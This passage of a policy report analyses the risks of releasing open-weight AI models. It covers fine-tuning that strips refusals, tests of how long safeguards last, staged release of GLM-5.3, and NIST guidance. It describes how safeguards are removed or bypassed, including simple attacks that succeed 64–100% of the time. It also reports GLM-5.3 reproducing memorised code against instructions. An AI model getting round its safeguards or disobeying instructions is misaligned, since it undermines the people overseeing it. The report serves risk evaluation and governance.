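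The measure is crude. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of them right by guessing and could score 0.24 once it stopped refusing. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model knows as much about dangerous questions as about harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues warn may overestimate the danger. They studied only two families of models, both now old, whose safeguards were not designed to resist tampering.

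Since fine-tuning on harmless data can also wear down refusal training, testers should check for accidental damage as well as for deliberate attacks.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They wanted to find out how capable an attacker could make it, and whether it would then exceed existing models. OpenAI also tracked a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers judged the model too far from the company's threshold for further training to matter.

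OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning, good training systems and a computing budget of $1 million or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version further for biology and another for hacking, and gave each a web browser. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3.

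| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Errors in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures | Below 36.4%, a score that the best fifth of 12 experts reached; above the other open models |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average; about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 |
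| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Solved none without hints |

The long questions about biological threats show most clearly why it matters which version is tested. The released model scored zero on them because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released version could have concluded that the model had no ability in this area.

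By contrast, the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training improved its scores only slightly. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

An attacker can also try the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

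1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* = *k*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower *α* means that a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. If *p* is 5%, for example, 12 attempts give a 46% chance of success when *α* is 1, but 16% when *α* is 0.5.

Using this formula, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws might make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. Test results therefore mean little unless testers report how many attempts they allowed.

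#### How the results affected the release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High in either area.

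OpenAI also considered how the altered gpt-oss compared with other open models. SecureBio found that it generally did better than R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. But Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. Their arrival made releasing gpt-oss easier to justify, although the model itself was no safer. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what people could do with open models. Wallace and colleagues said, a little more cautiously, that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

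#### What the study could not settle

Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the other open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. But their training data for hacking included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

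Small differences in the scores also mean little. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, while the model card reports a higher score for o3. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the card's results are based on the released one.

The most important limit is that OpenAI judged its own model. It chose the imagined attacker, the tests and the threshold, and its own advisory group reviewed the results. It also stood to benefit from a successful release. OpenAI did ask METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They received an early draft and some unpublished details, and had a one-hour question session with the study's authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent, and published its reasons for not adopting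 the other three urgent ones, along with the recommendations themselves. This is a useful precedent, although the reviewers only advised on the method and OpenAI still made the decision.

The hacking results are also an outdated guide to newer models. AISI has since found much stronger hacking abilities in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release models safely.

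### Describing the attacker first

Testers can mean very different things by "worst case." Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker a computing budget of at least $1 million. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, attacked their own, much smaller models with about 17 hours of training on two chips. Readers could not have compared the results if both groups had reported only that an attacker failed.

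*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers describe the attacker by six attributes before they start testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see a trial's data. Each attribute has several levels, which come from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The table applies the attributes to the gpt-oss study.

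| Attribute | What Wallace and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Expert in machine learning |
| Prior domain knowledge | Able to collect relevant training data |
| Organisational capacity | Not specified |
| Operational infrastructure | Good training systems |
| Financial capacity | At least $1 million for computing |
| Time horizon | Not specified |

The missing entries matter because making a biological weapon would take a laboratory, time and perhaps several people. A model that helps a state programme might therefore be little use to a lone amateur. A developer could also choose to test against a weak attacker to get a reassuring result. A standard could prevent this by setting a minimum attacker profile for each kind of danger.

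One profile may not be enough, because the person who alters a model need not be the one who misuses it. In OpenAI's study, an expert alters the model, but the biology threshold concerns help for novices, and the study does not describe the two separately. A test plan should have one profile for whoever alters the model and another for whoever uses it.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Few developers could afford to repeat OpenAI's study, and it isn't necessary for most models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers how a regulator could weigh the burden of an evaluation against the information it provides. If two evaluations are equally effective, the developer should be able to use the less burdensome one. Researchers would first have to work out how much information is enough, which evaluations are equally effective, and how to make them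 cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. The paper therefore recommends that evaluation designers document an evaluation's burden and effectiveness and compare them with those of the alternatives.

OpenAI's results suggest that a developer could save effort by first removing the refusals and adding a browser, then moving on to specialised training only if the model's score came close to the threshold. Those first two steps produced most of the improvement in biology and are much cheaper than collecting expert data for specialised training. Suppose that the threshold is 60 and specialised training adds at most 10 points. A developer could stop if the model scored 35 after the first two steps, since training could raise it only to 45, but not if it scored 55, since training could raise it to 65. The maximum gain from training is the weak point in this method, because few developers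 have published the measurements needed to estimate it.

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing required on how a release compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would go through standardised tests, and one well below could have a simplified evaluation. This saves work, but as closed models improve, a model can be well below them and still be dangerous.

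They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever something important changes, such as the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release. This would stop a developer from relying on a test of the hosted version when it later publishes the weights.

### Which safeguards last after release

A gap in a model's knowledge should last longer than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model what it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for others, removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats.

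Their software first searched the training documents for suspicious terms. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest filter, which used only the list of terms, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

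They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after the main training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one safeguard of that kind but made no difference to the filtered models. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

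O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. They expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Their attack used 24,453 documents from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

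#### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering offers little protection if someone gives the model the information that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. People supply information this way whenever they attach a document or let a model search the web.

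A later-stage safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find dangerous documents could read them without a model, so the model may add little. That argument applies less to a novice who can find a technical paper but needs help to understand it.

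#### How far the result extends

The filtered models were small, handled only text, and were weaker than other models of their size. The tests used multiple-choice questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the filtered models. Tse and colleagues say researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities, or how to identify that content reliably at scale.

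Removing only part of the hazardous material from a model's training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI removed some of this material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with about the same general capability, whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did similarly well in biology.

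Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic language. Hacking is probably a difficult case because it draws on general skills, such as programming and planning, that developers want to keep. This would help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot cut hacking data.

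### Why durability tests can mislead

Several research groups have tried to make later-stage safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method as the first to withstand the paper's rigorous tests. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers then found that the method held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities. Tse and colleagues add that some methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge only hide it, and that very little further training can bring it back.

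Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known attacks that earlier tests of such safeguards had left out, none of which required fine-tuning the models. On three sets of harmful requests, the attackers' success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The safeguards' designers had concentrated on attackers who retrain a model, and their tests provided little evidence about attackers who use a simpler method.

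The test questions can also produce misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model without dangerous knowledge could appear to have some, and an attack might seem to restore knowledge when it had only taught the model to guess better. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

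### What a standard could require now

Developers and outside testers already have the methods to meet the following requirements:

1. Before publishing weights, the developer tests the model without the provider's filters and again with the refusals removed, and reports both results. If the second result is close to a threshold, the developer adds specialised training and tests the model once more.
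2. The test plan describes who alters the model and who uses it, and sets the tools and the number of attempts.
3. Outside testers get the weights, and the developer publishes any recommendations it rejects.
4. If a developer claims that a safeguard will last, people who did not design it test it against several kinds of attack, including the supply of dangerous information at run time.

Passing a standard's tests would not guarantee that a model is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes him and reports that, in the same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass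 destruction.

The evidence also doesn't support using a fixed allowance for fine-tuning when calculating a safety margin. Altering gpt-oss hardly changed its hacking scores but raised one biology score from zero to above the expert baseline. An allowance of 8 points would have been more than enough for hacking but far too small for biology. Until researchers can predict such gains, developers have to measure them for each model and each danger.

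A standard also should not let a developer publish an otherwise unacceptable model because its safeguards seem hard to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how effective safeguards for open-weight models will ultimately be, although it predicts that combining several methods will help substantially. A standard should give credit for filtering training data only if the model still lacks the dangerous ability after testers have removed its refusals, trained it further and given it the information that was filtered out.

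## Releasing a model in stages

Some of the most useful evidence about a model comes from people who use it in their own work. A developer can collect that evidence and limit the danger by giving the model to a small group first, then widening access in stages. Each stage of such a release has a purpose, a defined set of recipients, evidence to gather, and a condition for moving on, whereas a simple delay needs only a date.

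OpenAI made the approach well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is too dangerous to publish. During a stage, testers would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

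(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

A developer that publishes only if the model passes testing therefore takes a 2.4% risk. If it publishes on a fixed date regardless of the results, the risk is still 10%. A fixed wait can still help by giving defenders time to repair their software, but its length should then depend on how long the repairs take.

### GLM-5.3, from hosted service to open weights

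Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. In its announcement, quoted by traeai, the company said the model's hacking abilities could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks". It was therefore "taking a staged approach to release", with selected security partners evaluating the model in controlled settings first.

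Accounts differ on who else could use the model at that point. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a programme that gave access only to selected security partners, while SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service already had it. Both may be right if subscribers got a more limited version. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the launch that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

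Z.ai had already tried the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium severity or worse. Some flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS.

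Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. It had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes these abilities as emergent and writes that they "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments.

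The model card gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

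Baptista and Chen attribute the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, which they describe as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Either way, GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as the closed models did. It was clearly worse than them at turning flaws into attacks, but much better than earlier open models. Part of its lead over Kimi K3 in the timed test comes from speed, because Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model produces text. That speed would also help an attacker with limited time.

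GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. According to the model card, every gain came from post-training, the further training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. A staging rule that applied only to new base models would not have covered GLM-5.3. Developers should therefore have to repeat the stages after any post-training that substantially improves a dangerous ability.

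#### The licence condition for large hosting companies

The licence lets people use, change, fine-tune and sell the model, with one main exception. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company must pass a safety review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to hosted models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

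This adds a check for the largest cloud companies after everyone else has received the weights. The check makes some sense because those companies could offer the model to more customers than anyone else, and their filters would partly replace the ones Z.ai can no longer run. But the $10 billion revenue threshold exempts smaller hosting companies and nearly all criminals.

### What outside testers found

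CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the model's weights came out. It rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). Anthropic released the team's own findings on 29 September.

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so these results don't show which model is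 better. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ExploitBench has only 41 tasks and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Z.ai's table shows a wider gap because it compares GLM-5.3 with a newer Anthropic model.

The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to discover a previously unknown browser flaw and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack using it worked.

Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could also benefit.

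Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and part of the contrast probably reflects the release channel, though the difference still affects anyone who downloads GLM-5.3. 证券时报 quotes no reply from Z.ai to the report, but says the company described three layers of protection at launch: one outside the model that blocks abusive requests, one that checks a task's purpose during the task, and the model's own training to refuse. Z.ai said then that only the refusal training would still work once the weights were public.

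Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested the released weights in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 30 October, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it got from one compromised application to internal services, found other routes through the network and coordinated its work across several machines. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, but it had seen closed models make similar progress, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

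Irregular's other tests give reason for caution about the scores for finding flaws. When the researchers planted flaws in open-source code, the model had often memorised the original. Code it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though they had told it not to. CyberGym also tests models on known flaws, so memory may have raised the scores there. But closed models also reproduce memorised code, so the comparison between models may still be fair.

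### Whether two weeks could have changed the decision

Coverage of the launch mentions a release date for the weights but no result that would have led Z.ai to withhold them. KIberblick says outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai may have had private conditions and may have strengthened the model's refusals, but Anthropic's bypass rates suggest that any improvement was not enough.

Two weeks was also too short for a public outside assessment to influence the decision. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 appeared 34 days after the hosted launch, and NIST published CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after that model's release. Testers can finish sooner if they run fewer tests. When AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July, they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and NIST warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

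The delay itself gave defenders little extra time. AISI had found that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, and two weeks adds only about 7% to 12% to that gap.

Repairs take time too. Suppose software maintainers fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. After *t* days, the number of the 2,436 known flaws still open would be

2,436 × 0.5<sup>*t*/30</sup>

At that rate, about 1,760 flaws would still be open after two weeks and 305 after 90 days. The repair rate is invented, and users also have to install each fix. But a two-week stage would end with most of the flaws open unless maintainers worked much faster or had received the reports earlier. Anyone who then downloaded the model could use it to look for the same flaws.

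KIberblick doubts that publishing the weights helped attackers much, because even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and an attacker who could afford suitable hardware could also have paid for the hosted model. But attackers can rent hardware, and the release also removed the two layers of protection. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes a more pessimistic view from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

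Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, told Reuters that before GLM-5.3 he knew of no case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. GLM-5.3's restricted stage had a purpose and a defined group of recipients, but no known condition for moving to the next stage, so it was closer to a delay with testing than to a full staged release.

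### Thinking Machines and the release of Inkling

Two weeks before Z.ai's launch, the American company Thinking Machines Lab explained in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) how it had decided to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The decision depends on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. To judge the model's safety, the developer tests what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The ecosystem is ready if organisations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and if researchers have developed AI tools for defence.

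For Inkling, the company relied on three kinds of test:

- Its own evaluations covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to put that knowledge to use, and harmful requests in text, images and audio.
- Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users.
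- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the models' worst abilities.

The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Besides comparing the models' abilities, it considered whether features such as image and audio input might make harmful abilities easier to use.

This reasoning worked because Inkling was not among the most capable models. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3 at building attacks, so a comparison with existing open models could not have justified releasing it. For such a model, the question about the ecosystem matters much more, and it is harder to answer because no single test measures whether a society is ready.

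Thinking Machines proposes expanding access and defences together. Defenders need capable models to build defences, but each expansion of access also gives more people the chance to misuse those models. The company suggests monitored access through an interface, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as possible stages. At each stage, the developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Like Seger and colleagues, the company thinks a model held back today may become safe enough to publish later.

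### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

A developer can also stop at a stage without promising to go further. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release. According to Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the company instead launched Project Glasswing to provide the model for defensive use. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

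Anthropic later separated its customers by need. Baptista and Chen report that only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 kept its cybersecurity safeguards. A developer can therefore have the same underlying model at two release stages at once, but only while it hosts the model itself.

Glasswing's members had much longer to prepare than Z.ai's partners. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about ten times the length of Z.ai's delay. But Anthropic did not control when that period would end, because its restrictions gave defenders a head start only until another developer published a similar model.

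Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. It also started a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives defenders access to Z.ai's models.

### What a standard would specify

A standard could set out stages like these for a model that is better at something dangerous than any existing open model:

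| Stage | Purpose | Recipients | Condition for moving on | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Find out how dangerous others could make the model | Independent testers, who use the weights on the developer's machines | Worst-case results leave the required safety margin | The margin is too small |
| Defensive access | Repair weaknesses before attackers find them | Vetted software maintainers, security teams and operators of essential services | Maintainers have fixed an agreed share of the serious flaws | Repairs fall behind, or a recipient misuses the model |
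| Hosted service | Learn how the public uses the model | Customers, with filters and monitoring | Misuse stays below an agreed level, and the outside tests still hold | Someone uses the model in a serious attack |
| Open weights | Provide the full benefits of openness | Anyone | None | The developer can no longer stop |

**Minimum time.** CAISI's two GLM reports suggest that outside testing takes about a month, although testers who had the weights from the first day might need less. The time for defensive access should depend on repairs. A standard could require at least 30 days and extend the stage until maintainers have fixed, for example, 80% of the serious flaws, which would take about 70 days at the repair rate assumed above. Defences against biological dangers may take years to build, so waiting a few weeks would do little, and the decision should depend almost entirely on the safety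 margin.

A developer should also have to review any model it is holding back by a set date. Thinking Machines points out that stages have to move quickly for what defenders learn to stay relevant. A model that stays in one stage for a year may be obsolete by the time anyone else gets it.

**Vetting.** Z.ai and Anthropic both ran their own access programmes. Under a standard, the criteria for recipients should be public, and someone other than the developer, such as a national testing institute, should apply them. Refused applicants should get a reason and a way to appeal. Recipients would need to keep accounts secure, report flaws to whoever maintains the affected software, and accept monitoring. They should not get copies of the weights during these stages, because the weights could leak.

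Evidence from a hosted stage applies only partly to open weights. Months without serious misuse might mean that the model is harmless, or only that the provider's filters worked. A good record as a hosted service therefore cannot replace the outside tests.

**Stopping.** The developer should write down the grounds for stopping before a stage begins, when it doesn't yet know the results. If it stops, it can keep the model at the current stage, retrain it, or publish a weaker version. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence on 27 August, one day before the large one. It could have published Flash and held the large model back for longer, provided that Flash had passed its own tests.

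### Favouritism and lost research access

Besides getting a chance to defend themselves, early recipients learn about flaws in other companies' software and can build products before their competitors get the model. According to 证券时报, Z.ai said in September that security had become the first field in which GLM-5.3 earned large-scale revenue, and that 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and operations. Z.ai therefore has a commercial interest in its relations with the companies it might choose as partners.

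Access has also followed national lines. All the testing partners that ChinaTechNews names are Chinese, while Baptista and Chen describe Glasswing's members as a consortium of Western companies. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil may run the same vulnerable software as one in Beijing or New York, but neither programme was likely to prioritise that hospital's defenders. Outside vetting would reduce favouritism, and a standard could reserve places for volunteer maintainers and for defenders from countries without a frontier developer. Reporting flaws to maintainers promptly would help people who never get access.

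Staged release can also delay researchers who study a model's internals or adapt it to a neglected language. They may have no role in defending software, so a programme for security partners would exclude them. A two-week wait does them little harm, but after six months they could be working on a model that others have already surpassed. A standard can limit the harm by letting researchers use the weights on the developer's machines during the testing stage, and by exempting models that do not advance any dangerous ability. Inkling would probably have qualified for this exemption.

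### Stages that always end in release

GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 both ended up as open downloads, so a critic could conclude that staged release only delays full publication. Commercial pressure makes full publication more likely, because customers plan around the date a developer has promised to release the weights, and a developer that breaks that promise loses money and goodwill.

Several releases in a row are not enough to show that the checks are ineffective. If the stages stopped one model in ten on average, ten models in a row would still pass about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Some stages also serve their purpose even when the weights are eventually released, because publishing a model is the right result if maintainers have repaired the flaws that made it dangerous.

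The developer's advance commitments are more informative. A standard should forbid developers from promising a date for open weights before the last restricted stage is over. They could instead announce the conditions for release, then publish the results and the reasons for their decision. Under that rule, Z.ai could have said on 14 August that it hoped to publish GLM-5.3 soon, but not that the weights would be available in two weeks.

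## How a model-sharing standard would be written

An auditor could easily enforce a rule against promising a release date too early, because an announcement either contains a date or doesn't. Most of the other rules a sharing standard needs are harder to check. For each rule, the standard's drafters would have to decide whether to specify what developers must do, what result they must achieve or what they must publish.

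### Process, performance and disclosure

A standard can require a developer to carry out an activity (a process requirement), ensure that the model achieves a set result (a performance requirement), or publish information (a disclosure requirement).

| Kind | Example for an open-weight release | What an auditor can check | How a developer could comply without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Test the model with its refusals removed | Test plans, logs and the testers' qualifications | Run a weak test, or ignore a bad result |
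| Performance | The altered model must not raise novices' success at a set laboratory task by more than 5 percentage points | The result, by repeating the test | Train the model to do badly on that test alone |
| Disclosure | Publish test methods and results 14 days before the weights | Whether the report exists and matches the records | Describe a dangerous model accurately, then release it |

Process requirements are the easiest to meet on paper. Suppose one developer gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives the same model 12. The second would usually report a higher success rate, but both would have met a requirement to "test for hacking ability". The standard therefore also has to set the number of attempts.

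A performance requirement limits risk more directly and lets the developer choose how to comply, for example by filtering the training data or publishing a weaker version. But it is only as reliable as the test used to check compliance, and an auditor needs the weights to repeat that test properly.

Disclosure works unusually well for open-weight models in one respect, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the published tests. Irregular, for example, found signs of memorised code in GLM-5.3, but Z.ai had already released the model, so the finding could not affect the decision to publish. A release rule therefore also needs a performance limit. Without one, a developer could run every test, report the results and still publish a model that did alarmingly well at building weapons.

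### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, is the American government's most detailed advice on releasing dangerous models. This second draft considers only the marginal risk of models that people could deliberately misuse to cause serious harm. It sets seven objectives: identify the risks, plan for them, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before deployment, respond to misuse, and disclose how the company did all this. For each, it lists practices, recommendations and records to keep.

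If a developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". Three of the four recommendations under that practice begin with "Consider". One is to leave a margin of safety, which should be larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. An appendix suggests hosting a model before publishing its weights, or starting with a limited audience such as cybersecurity professionals.

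The draft does not set a maximum acceptable risk. The developer records that the risk was within its own tolerance, so a developer with a high tolerance could follow all the advice and publish almost any model. In the terms used above, AI 800-1 consists almost entirely of process and disclosure.

Its lists of records would still be useful to a drafter. For each attempt to break a model's safeguards, the developer should record the testers' goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access. If real attackers would have more time or money than the testers, the developer can compensate by making the testers' task easier. An auditor could check these details, which would make it harder to pass off a weak test as a serious one.

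AI 800-1 remains unfinished. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the draft as "processing consultation" from that date. In early December 2026, NIST's list of AI announcements included the second draft but no final version. The draft took its definition of a dual-use model from the Biden executive order, which was revoked five days after the draft was announced.

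### Different rules for open developers

Schuett, Williams and colleagues responded to the first draft in a paper with the same title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in their own names. They argued that developers of open models need different treatment. Their reasons included that an open model's safeguards can be removed, that its release can't be reversed, and that the developer can't keep it from particular people, such as terrorists.

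They wanted NIST to tell these developers to consider alternatives to open release and to assess highly capable models more extensively. They also proposed that developers not open-source a model "more capable than all existing models". NIST said it had made the second draft more useful to developers who release models openly, but its main text contains no such rule.

The proposed rule is short enough to go straight into a standard, but it does not define "more capable". GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the closed models at finding software flaws but well below them at turning flaws into attacks. A rule about overall ability would have let Z.ai publish it, while a rule that counted each test separately might not have.

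Schuett and colleagues also objected to how the first draft used risk thresholds. The draft recommended comparing a model's estimated risk with a level the developer considered acceptable, but they thought such estimates were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred capability thresholds, set with the help of risk estimates. The second draft moved some way towards this by asking developers to work out in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability would require.

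Schuett and colleagues also propose that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. This could make process requirements harder to meet with paperwork alone, because the developer has to explain why its tests are sufficient as well as show that it ran them. A safety case for a hosted model would rely partly on the provider's filters, so the developer would need a new safety case before publishing the weights. The proposal would apply only above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which could exempt a small model distilled from a dangerous one.

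### NIST's drafts of 2026

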